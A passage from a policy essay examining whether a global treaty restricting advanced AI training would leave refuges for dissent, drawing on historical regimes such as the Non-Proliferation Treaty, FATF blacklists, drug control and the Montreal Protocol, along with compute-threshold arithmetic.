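Somin's alternative is voluntary cooperation among a few major powers. The Cato Institute version cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a success. That treaty restricted its members' trade in the chemicals it controlled with states that had not joined, so even the kind of agreement Somin prefers put some pressure on them.

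### Heretics and printers in a divided Europe

Historians have turned Gibbon's contrast between Rome and modern Europe into a theory of why Europe became rich. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's later development depended on no empire ever reuniting it. Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, focuses on the people the authorities wanted to silence. In this account, no European state was unusually tolerant, but rulers could suppress an idea for good only if they all agreed on what to ban and enforced the ban together, and they rarely managed either. The members of a global AI regime are trying to solve the same coordination problem, for what they believe is a much better reason.

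Several careers Mokyr describes show how the mechanism worked. In 1723 the King of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff forty-eight hours to leave or hang. Wolff found refuge in a post in Marburg, outside Prussia, but the policy changed only when a new king invited him back in 1740. The sceptic Pierre Bayle settled in Rotterdam after the French authorities closed the Protestant academy where he taught. They burned one of his books, which brought it more readers. Mokyr reports that they also jailed his brother, supposedly out of frustration at being unable to reach Bayle, and the brother died in prison.

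Division did not always protect people. Michael Servetus, a physician with heretical views on the Trinity, escaped from Catholic captivity in France and went to Protestant Geneva, where the authorities burned him in 1553. Both sides wanted him dead, even though they were enemies. In 1415, a church council had burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, although Europe was already full of independent states. The medieval church may be a closer parallel to an AI regime than Rome is, because it set rules across many countries that kept their own rulers and armies. A century after Hus, Martin Luther survived largely because a German prince was willing to hide him.

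Writers who could not leave could still be published abroad. In a VoxEU column, Mokyr writes that two of Galileo's banned works came out in Strasbourg in 1635 and Leiden in 1638, while Galileo was under house arrest near Florence. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam misled the censors by printing "Hamburg" on the title page of the *Tractatus*.

Mokyr also tried to measure how much thinkers moved. The preliminary 2005 paper uses reference works and a database to trace the lives of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, nearly all European. They averaged 3.7 moves each. Those born in Germany, which was split among many rulers, averaged 5.1, and those born in France, a large kingdom, averaged 2.8. The average was highest, at 4.8, for people born between 1500 and 1550, and stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 for those born after 1600. Mokyr had reasoned that movement might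 decline as persecution eased and fewer people needed to flee.

These numbers are weak evidence that refuge mattered. They include moves within a country, and they do not distinguish scholars fleeing the Inquisition from scholars taking a better salary. Italy was divided too, yet Italians averaged only 3.3 moves. Birthplace, period and length of life together account for about 8 percent of the variation between individuals. The theory is also hard to refute because it can explain both frequent moves and few moves. Thinkers who moved often may have been using refuges, and those who stayed at home may have had rulers who stopped persecuting people who could easily leave. Mokyr acknowledges this problem and calls the results suggestive. Comparing Europe with a unified empire such as China would be a better test, but the sample contains too few people from outside Europe.

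A more basic objection is that the states that sheltered one another's heretics also fought one another constantly. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed millions of people in and around Germany. Mokyr accepts that such wars sometimes did enough damage to wipe out the benefits of division. The VoxEU column reports a consensus among scholars that the benefits were larger in the very long run, but that judgement is about wars from which Europe recovered.

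India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history, and none had an industrial revolution of its own. Mokyr argues that Europe differed because it combined many governments with a single community of scholars, who wrote in Latin, read one another's books and competed for reputation across the continent. A banned author could therefore find both a publisher and an audience abroad. Power was also divided within states, among local courts, universities and guilds, so some of the protection for dissenters did not depend on borders. A global regime could in principle keep that protection even if every state joined.

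If Mokyr is right about the community of scholars, a coalition could make a refuge much less useful without conquering it. The MIRI draft's embargo and ban on sharing restricted research would leave the holdout with few new chips and few foreign colleagues. The holdout's engineers might show that a larger model was safe but have trouble getting anyone in a member state to check the work. European book bans failed partly because smugglers could carry foreign editions back into the countries that had banned them.

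## Whether enforcement would reach every state and every subject

Step 2 of the argument holds that once a regime enforces its rules on non-members, no jurisdiction lies outside its reach. That could be false because some states are too dangerous to coerce or too useful to the states that would coerce them, or because a rule about training AI does not cover a country's other affairs. Older regimes provide decent evidence about which states coercion reaches. There is no track record for how far an AI rule would spread into other matters, but some simple arithmetic helps.

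### The nuclear treaty's outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations that have never joined. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has no nuclear programme, but the other three built nuclear weapons and kept them.

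Other governments tried to stop India and Pakistan. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, several exporting countries set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep their technology out of weapons programmes. When India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, the United States sanctioned both. It had lifted nearly all of these sanctions by the end of September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India can now buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its bombs. Israel has faced even less pressure. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently agreed that Washington would stop pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as long as Israel neither tested its weapons nor announced them.

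North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its Yongbyon reactor but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and first tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have failed to disarm it.

To stop suspected weapons programmes, states used force mainly against members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that American inspectors later found Iraq had already abandoned.

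Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in late February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal that June but left the nuclear dispute for later talks. In September the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran to the Security Council, though Rowe (2026), in *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for breaching nuclear agreement*, thought meaningful action unlikely. In October Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the United States as still waging war on Iran.

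The fighting had apparently paused by 1 November. That day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had warned that Iran could leave the treaty if fighting resumed. Two weeks later, the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quoted a senior member of parliament, but withdrawal was still only a demand. Iran therefore remained in the treaty during and after two rounds of bombing.

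Nearly every country has joined, so attacks on members are not evidence that joining invites attack. A better explanation is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no bomb when they were attacked, and no great power was willing to fight for them. But India, Pakistan and Israel also went years without a bomb, and nobody destroyed their programmes then. The United States had a strong motive to tolerate Pakistan's programme during the 1980s, because it was arming Afghan rebels through Pakistan. There are only a few cases, and each has its own history.

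Taiwan is an example of a state outside a treaty that yielded to pressure. Scher and colleagues point out that it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors. They propose a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan once had a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which Taiwan relied on for its defence, ended the programme in 1988 without military force by making Taiwan shut down a research reactor.

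### A blacklist for the world's banks

The enforcement of rules against money laundering provides more cases of coercion. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but almost every country undergoes a review against its standards, and FATF publishes two lists of those that fall short. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix their weaknesses. FATF asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks to business with countries on the blacklist and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures that can mean refusing that business altogether. FATF cannot fine anyone. If its lists work, it is because banks treat customers from a listed country as a risk.

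FATF published its first blacklist in 2000. It included Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants that had licensed some 400 shell banks, which had no real presence there. FATF called for countermeasures in 2001, Nauru abolished the banks, and FATF took it off the list in 2005. Larger countries have also changed their laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalize terrorist financing. Morse attributes this to international banks moving money out of listed countries, which raises the cost of refusing to comply.

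Economists disagree about how much grey-listing reduces the flow of money into a country. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimate that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They compared the quarters around each listing, controlling for global conditions. A separate test for a sudden break at the date of publication gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Several earlier studies they review, including one by Kudrle of 38 tax havens, found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui think annual data hid the drop. But if the earlier studies were right, governments rewrote their laws for fear of a loss that seldom came, and a coalition could get many weak states to comply with little more than a threat.

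Listing has side effects that outlast it. Countries that leave the grey list recover only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows, by Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have dropped. Their study also cites evidence that listed countries receive less development aid, and an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap poor countries in cycles of superficial compliance. It does not try to establish whether listing reduces money laundering. Some governments have also used FATF's standards as grounds for restricting charities and human rights groups. FATF opened a study of such unintended consequences in 2021.

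Countries continue to move on and off the grey list. In June 2026 FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia, which had completed their action plans. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma. Iran and North Korea are already so heavily sanctioned that being on one more list does them fairly little further harm.

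Russia was not on the blacklist. FATF suspended its membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist it, but some members are friendly to Russia. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, but FATF did not list the country.

### Which states could still refuse

On this evidence, weak outsiders comply, often before anyone carries out a threat, while armed or well-connected ones either get an exemption or face sanctions they can survive. Iran fits neither description well, because it is weaker than its enemies but has still refused to comply, despite enormous losses.

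A coalition led by the United States and China would face seven other nuclear-armed states: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some of them would probably join. If India stayed out, it would be a far better refuge than North Korea, because it has elections, an argumentative press and many engineers. It could shelter dissidents and publish the results of a training run that the regime forbade. Step 2 is a claim about every state, so it is likely to be false as long as one such country remains outside.

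The embargo would still hurt India despite its nuclear arsenal, because India cannot yet manufacture advanced AI chips and its existing ones would wear out within several years. It could perhaps complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year. Ten years later, it might have no hardware fast enough for a run that anyone would learn from.

The coalition might also take greater risks than governments took over India's bomb. The world could live with one more nuclear power, but if the coalition believes that one superintelligence would kill everyone, it cannot tolerate an exemption for India. Nuclear weapons also do not deter every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, and in June Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers deep inside Russia. Nobody responded with a nuclear weapon. A coalition could hope to carry out a cyberattack on one data centre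 without provoking a nuclear response, though it would be risking a large number of lives.

Advanced AI might weaken this protection further. Scher and colleagues list capabilities that "undermine strategic deterrence and incentivize first strikes" among the dangers of AI. Deterrence depends on a country's ability to hit back after a surprise attack. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, break into the systems that relay launch orders, or shoot down the few missiles that survive. This is speculative, and an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities. The defender could also respond with decoys and more launchers.

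How long a nuclear-armed state could remain a refuge depends largely on what AI the enforcers are allowed to build. Under a ban, nobody gets the AI that would find its submarines, so the refuge could last as long as its arsenal does, although members could still use the models they had when the ban began, and these may already help somewhat with the search. Under a monopoly, the states that control the joint project could eventually disarm a holdout they once had to leave alone. Step 2 may therefore be false when a monopoly begins and become true later.

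### A country without advanced AI

Suppose the coalition does stop a non-member from training large models. On a narrow reading, the country has lost one technology but keeps its laws, its courts and control of its borders. The MIRI draft regulates chips, training and some research, but Article VIII permits work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The nuclear treaty works in much the same way, and few people would say Switzerland lost its independence when it gave up the option of building a bomb.

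The usual reply is that a country needs an economy and an army to keep control of its courts and borders, and that both may come to depend on AI. Under a ban, an outsider would fall behind because of the embargo rather than the training limit, which would hold members to the same level of AI as everyone else. Only members could replace their old chips, so within a decade the outsider's hospitals, banks and air defences might run on hardware it rented from coalition data centres.

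Governments have used that kind of dependence before. Swift, a network based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks. In 2012 it cut off a number of Iranian banks on the European Union's orders, and in 2022 it did the same to several Russian ones. Governments were using a payments network to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear program and on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. A country that rents its computing power could face similar pressure over a fugitive or a hostile newspaper, even if the treaty mentions neither.

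The narrow reading is more plausible under a ban than under a monopoly. Under a ban, a non-member without chips would be poorer and more dependent, but it would face no AI much better than its own. If a monopoly's joint project had AI decades ahead of anything the non-member owned, the non-member might keep its courts only as long as the project's owners did not object to their judgments.

### From data centres to private computers

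The rule itself may also spread, because a limit on computing does not stay still. The MIRI draft leaves chip clusters unmonitored up to the equivalent of sixteen H100s. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Sixteen of them, working at half their rated speed, manage

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

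They would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Either way, hardly anyone would try it, so inspectors can concentrate on large data centres.

However, developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, a 243-fold reduction.

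| Years of threefold gains | FLOP for the same capability | Time on sixteen H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 64 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 7 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | 9 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days | 3 months |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 16 hours | 11 days |

The draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. At this rate, training a model with the capability that the treaty set out to forbid would take less compute than that after a little more than four years, and anyone could then lawfully train one without telling the regime. The Technical Body could respond by lowering the thresholds. But to keep pace over five years, it would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster by the same factor of 243, to about a fifteenth of one H100, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer already has.

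Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a cluster of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A power station or a satellite image may reveal a large site, but a few chips in a university basement look like any other computers. To find them, inspectors would need sales records, informants or a right to enter the building. They would have no right to enter in a non-member state, so the coalition would have to rely on spies and on pressure to make the local government search.

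These figures are rough. The table counts only arithmetic, and a single chip might not have enough memory to train the same model. Some methods that greatly reduce the computing needed for huge runs may help much less with small ones. Scher and colleagues also deliberately set the limit below the scale at which they expect models to be dangerous with the methods of 2025. If danger started at a thousand times the limit, the same rate of progress would take a little over six more years to bring dangerous models within reach of the same machines. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

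The draft also forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training on models that existed before the treaty, because many people already have copies of powerful ones. From the start, a private cluster of sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about five months.

### What a research ban changes

All but the first row of the table assume that somebody keeps discovering better methods. If nobody does, the forbidden training run would still take sixteen H100s four years in 2040, and the regime could keep ignoring clusters that small. This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, and would rather restrict these people's work than inspect millions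 of homes.

That does reduce the surveillance needed, but it extends the regime to universities and journals. It also creates a new reason to enforce the rules on non-members, because a paper from abroad with a better training method makes dangerous models cheaper to build everywhere, including on private computers in member states, whereas a large data centre abroad can train only one such model at a time. MIRI accepts that research in non-members could, at the extreme, cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a country with few chips many years. A country with no large data centres might then face sanctions because of its computer scientists' research, which goes far beyond the narrow reading.

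Governments have restricted knowledge before. As Scher and colleagues describe, American law has since 1946 treated most information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the United States restricted encryption as though it were a weapon until 1996. The encryption rules worked poorly. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, sent its source code abroad as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. Nuclear secrecy has worked better, but building a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, whereas using an idea for training AI requires only chips that people already own.

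A ban that some people evaded could still delay efficiency gains. If it slowed them from threefold a year to 30 percent a year, the 243-fold improvement would take about 21 years instead of five. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so the regime might still have to choose, before the halt ended, between inspecting private computers and giving up its limit.

### Barnett's argument about world government

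Matthew Barnett (2023) followed this reasoning to its conclusion in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade. Barnett argued that sustaining such a pause for long enough would probably require a world government.

Part of the argument is that a country that broke the pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, so a government could refuse to join without being reckless or ignorant. Barnett compares such countries with tax havens. Nearly every government would gain if tax havens disappeared, but they survive because each one profits from undercutting other countries, and the profit from AI would be much larger. Some holdouts might give in only after a war.

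The other part is about cost. From an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett calculates that about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the limit in the MIRI draft, could eventually be enough to train AI at a human level. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 percent, about a decade of progress would undo the increase. Better methods come mostly from small experiments and published papers. Barnett thinks that a regime would need global monitoring to stop both, and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

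As an illustration, Barnett quotes a scene by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that officers monitor for signs of forbidden work. Barnett claims that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly fail without something like it, but calls that conclusion uncertain and does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting such surveillance. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* relies on the same argument when it warns that enforcing a pause could lead to permanent global tyranny.

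The tax comparison only partly holds. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals, with a rule that lets participating countries collect tax that a haven fails to charge. The havens lost much of their reason to refuse, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent in 2025. This did not require a world government, but the United States objected to the scheme, and in June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. A coalition can discipline Bermuda much as FATF disciplined Nauru, but Barnett is right to doubt that the same methods would work on a large country with much to gain.

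Barnett also assumes that chips and methods will keep improving at roughly their past rates, which the research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. It is hard to know how much policing that ban would need. If most researchers obeyed the law and journals refused forbidden papers, it might need little more than the existing controls on nuclear secrets. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cautions against ruling out extraordinary international effort, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Frightened people might cooperate with rules they would resist today.

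Governments might also refuse. Many would prefer to let the limit lapse if keeping it eventually meant searching homes and censoring universities in countries that had never joined. Barnett's police state would follow only if they valued the pause more than the freedoms it would take away. Otherwise the coalition would enforce the limit only at the large data centres it could see, leaving private computers as a kind of refuge that no government had chosen to provide.

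## Whether a mistaken rule would become permanent

Suppose the coalition succeeds and nobody trains a model above its limit. According to premise 3, people would struggle to correct the limit if it were a mistake, because correction comes mainly from outside. But to correct a rule, people have to learn that it is wrong, and then someone with the power to change it has to do so. A country with a different rule may help a lot with one of these steps and hardly at all with the other.

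### How people learn that a rule is wrong

People usually discover that a rule is too lax through the harm it allows. West German pharmacies began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957, and dozens of other countries later allowed it. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and companies began withdrawing it. The United States had never approved it, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Her caution spared many American families, but the doctors who discovered the harm worked in countries that had allowed the drug.

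A stricter country mainly limits the damage from other countries' lax rules. An AI regime could lose this protection if every government relied on the same safety tests, because a dangerous model that passed them would be allowed to operate everywhere. People can also learn from harm only if enough of them survive it, which is why supporters of a ban want the limit well below the point of danger.

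A rule that is too strict is harder to notice, because its costs are benefits that nobody ever sees. After thalidomide, Congress tightened American drug law, and in the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the medicines available in the United States and Britain. Many had reached British patients years earlier. Propranolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1965, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973. Without Britain's example, Americans might have suspected that their rules were costing lives, but they would have had trouble estimating how many. (Britain had also approved practolol, a related drug that damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it, so the looser rule had victims too.)

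Comparing a holdout's results with those of states that follow the rule can mislead. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that Russia and China relaxed some of their restrictions and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did. It describes those vaccines as less effective, but attributes this to the West's lead in medical research. Someone who looked only at the results might have blamed the looser rules. Similarly, an accident at a holdout's data centre might show that the limit was wise, or only that the holdout had poor engineers.

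A rule can also target the wrong technology, forbidding harmless work while the real danger develops elsewhere. The MIRI draft limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, and they acknowledge the concern that their plan depends too heavily on the current way of building AI. They see early signs of change in models that perform better when given more computing time to answer a question. Approaches other than deep learning might need so much less computing power that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue one.

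Somebody would probably discover this kind of mistake through a surprise, such as an old model that performs far better with a new prompting method. A country that allowed more research might find one sooner, but if the research was dangerous, that country would also be closer to causing the disaster.

A place under another rule therefore seems most valuable when the regime is too strict. Even then, people would have some evidence without such a place. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect many to remain in use under the ban. When the regime began, people would already have years of experience with models above its limit. They could learn from that experience what they had given up by not building more of these models, but they could learn much less about models a hundred times larger.

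### Hanson on government without rivals

The economist Robin Hanson worries that a government with no competitors would decay. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that some systems keep improving while others become rigid with age. Industries with many competing firms tend to innovate, but individual firms grow more slowly as they get older. Large software programs become rigid because new features tie together parts that used to be separate. Each later change then takes more work, until the owners rewrite the program from scratch.

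To Hanson, legal systems seem to age in much the same way. The emperor Justinian simplified Roman law. Napoleon later adapted Justinian's code, and French and other European conquests spread the adapted version around the world. A world government could still reorganise its laws as Justinian did, but no outsider with better laws could conquer it or win over its citizens.

Hanson leaves open whether global governance would behave more like a competitive industry or ageing software, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough. A regime with a single limit on training might be simple and modular enough. The MIRI draft would also need chip registers, a list of permitted training techniques and a body that classifies research, and officials would keep revising all of these as the technology changed.

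Competition can also correct a whole society that has drifted into bad habits. *Dangers of Competent Governance*, another Overcoming Bias post, argues that stronger government leaves less room for competition and so lets a society drift further. But Hanson does not think every world government would last. An earlier Overcoming Bias post predicts that a first attempt would promise too much, underestimate local complaints and end with many people vowing "never again". In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries most about a competent government with bad values. On this view, a clumsy AI regime would collapse before its mistakes became permanent. People who think the regime is all that prevents a superintelligence would find little comfort in that.

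Hanson has also given a reason to doubt that refuges help much. In *The World Forager Elite*, also on Overcoming Bias, he asks why dozens of sovereign countries adopted similar restrictions on nuclear power, aircraft and human cloning when any of them could have gained by being different. He answers that regulators belong to a worldwide culture of elites, who talk until they agree. A regulator who departs from the consensus takes far more blame for a failure than one who follows it. Policy therefore varies more over time than from place to place.

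Hanson's 2020 post exaggerates how uniform countries are. It says that authorities everywhere had rejected trials that deliberately infect volunteers with Covid, but Britain began one in 2021. Sweden avoided the lockdowns that most of Europe imposed. Still, if Hanson is even partly right, some countries that stayed outside an AI regime would copy its limit anyway, and nobody would learn anything from their independence.

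### Coca leaf and cannabis

International drug control is one of the few regimes that cover nearly the whole world. Its main treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, has more than 180 members and also affects non-members. Members may export a listed drug only up to the importing country's estimated need. If a government submits no estimate, the International Narcotics Control Board can make one for it, whether or not the country has joined. The Board can also recommend that members stop trading in these drugs with a country that seriously endangers the treaty's aims. A hospital in a non-member state may therefore depend on the Board for its morphine.

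The Convention put coca leaf in Schedule I alongside cocaine and called for an end to coca chewing within 25 years. People in the Andes had chewed the leaf for millennia. The listing relied on rulings by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1952 and 1954, which WOLA, a Washington group that campaigns for human rights in Latin America, describes as deeply biased. In 1995 a study by WHO and a UN research institute found that the leaf caused no apparent harm to health. The United States threatened to withdraw funding, and WHO never formally published the study.

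In 2009 Bolivia proposed an amendment to remove the ban on chewing coca. The amendment would have taken effect automatically if no member had rejected it within 18 months, but the United States and more than a dozen others objected. In 2011 Bolivia announced that it was leaving the Convention, and it asked to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that exempts a state from part of a treaty. Objections from a third of the members, or about 62 states, would have blocked the reservation. Only 15 objected, and in January 2013 Bolivia rejoined with the right to let its people chew coca.

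Leaving gave Bolivia an exemption but did not change the rule for other countries. Bolivia then used its membership to request WHO's first critical review of coca leaf, with Colombia's support. According to Busby's *Coca Prohibition Is More Harmful Than The Plant Itself*, a WHO-commissioned report found no significant risk in consuming the raw leaf, but "substantial public health harms" from efforts to control it.

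In December 2025 WHO's expert committee nevertheless recommended keeping coca in Schedule I. According to the Amsterdam research institute TNI, its reasons included that people can extract cocaine from the leaf and that removing coca from the schedule would weaken controls on cocaine production. IDPC's *WHO upholds coca leaf ban, defying evidence and ignoring Indigenous rights* (2025) calls the studies behind the original listing flawed and racially biased. Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca review denouement*, call the committee's reading of the rule on convertible substances controversial.

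These critics have long campaigned for reform, and the committee's worry about cocaine is not foolish, since a government could accept that the leaf is harmless and still want to control the crop. Either way, ignorance is a poor explanation for the delay, because millions of people chewed coca throughout those six decades and anyone could have studied its effects.

Cannabis policy changed a little more. Uruguay legalised the drug in 2013 and Canada in 2018, and both stayed in the Convention while plainly breaking its rule against non-medical use. The Board complained, but nobody imposed sanctions on either country. Pressure from banks had more effect in Uruguay, where several pharmacies stopped selling cannabis in 2017 after American banks, which had to follow US law, threatened to cut off Uruguayan banks that served cannabis sellers.

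In December 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to take cannabis out of Schedule IV, the Convention's strictest list. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so the treaty still forbids recreational sales. WHO had recommended the change because of evidence that cannabis has medical uses, which the Convention had always allowed doctors and scientists to investigate. Uruguay and Canada both voted in favour, but WHO did not base its recommendation on their experience of recreational sales. Refuge therefore explains only part of this correction, which was small for a rule nearly 60 years old.

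### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It restricted trade with non-members but exempted those that could show they were following its rules. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, so there was no country outside the Protocol to compare with members when judging whether the rules were right.

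The Montreal Protocol originally required members only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Measurements of the atmosphere soon showed that this rule was too lax, so members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. No refuge contributed to finding the mistake, since scientists in any country could measure the ozone overhead.

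The replacements caused a different problem. Manufacturers first turned to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then increasingly to HFCs, which do not damage it at all. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and the one most common in car air conditioners warms the planet well over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Protocol's limits did not account for this warming because its members had written them to protect ozone. Governments knew about the warming by 1997, when they included HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They were then trying to limit HFCs under that treaty while still encouraging them under the ozone treaty.

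In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius, island states threatened by rising seas, proposed extending the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. India and China resisted for years, partly because the alternatives were expensive. In October 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades, with later deadlines for poorer countries and a fund to help them pay. The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019 for the states that had ratified it. Its ban on trade in HFCs with states that have not ratified it begins in 2033.

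This is a clear counterexample to premise 3, because members of a universal regime corrected its mistake themselves. But the Protocol did not restrict HFCs until the Kigali Amendment, so members had been free to set different rules for them. The European Union began phasing HFC-134a out of new cars' air conditioners in 2011, which helped create a market for substitutes. Members with different rules provided some of what people might otherwise have needed from a refuge.

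### Why ozone rules changed sooner than drug rules

Even the ozone treaty was slow, since 19 years passed between Kyoto and Kigali. Drug control has been slower, even though its voting rules make change easier. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can reclassify a drug under the 1961 Convention by a simple majority. Under the Montreal Protocol, if members cannot reach consensus, speeding up cuts to a listed chemical requires two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both rich and poor countries.

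Control over proposals matters more. UNODC's *Three new psychoactive substances and coca leaf under critical review* (2025) describes how WHO recommends whether to reclassify a drug and the Commission then votes on that recommendation. If WHO recommends no change, a majority that wants one has no recommendation to adopt. Under the Montreal Protocol, any member can propose an amendment, as Micronesia and Mauritius did. Expert panels also reassess the science and technology at least every four years, so nobody has to persuade an official to begin a review.

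Money also helped, because some of the companies that had made CFCs could sell the replacements, and later the replacements for HFCs. Coca growers had no such corporate allies. Arguments about ozone are also easier to settle, because satellites can measure it, whereas opponents of coca reform can accept the health evidence and still fear that reform would lead to more cocaine.

But the most important difference may be that the ozone treaty's members were adding restrictions, while Bolivia wanted to remove one. The drug control system can add restrictions quickly. In August 2025 WHO announced that the expert meeting reviewing coca would also consider three new synthetic drugs. By April 2026 the Commission had placed all three under international control (WHO 2026), and coca leaf had been on the list for 65 years.

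Members of the ozone treaty have also loosened a rule. When rich countries' ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide, took effect in 2005, members granted exemptions to strawberry growers and others who had no good substitute. They reviewed these exemptions regularly and granted fewer over time. Members could exempt particular users while keeping the ban, which is much easier to agree on than admitting that a ban was a mistake.

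Both treaties also let members adopt stricter rules at home, but not laxer ones. This makes it easier to discover that a global limit is too lax than that it is too strict. A cautious member can try a lower limit and show that it is affordable, as the European Union did with car air conditioners. But a member has to break the treaty, leave it or obtain an exemption before it can try a higher one.

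### Changing the rules in the MIRI draft

Both versions of the MIRI draft treaty have unlimited duration and provide for a review conference every three years. The conference is meant to assure that the treaty's purposes "are being realized", so delegates might discuss whether the ban was working without asking whether it was still necessary. Such reviews can achieve little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has similar ones every five years, and its 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document.

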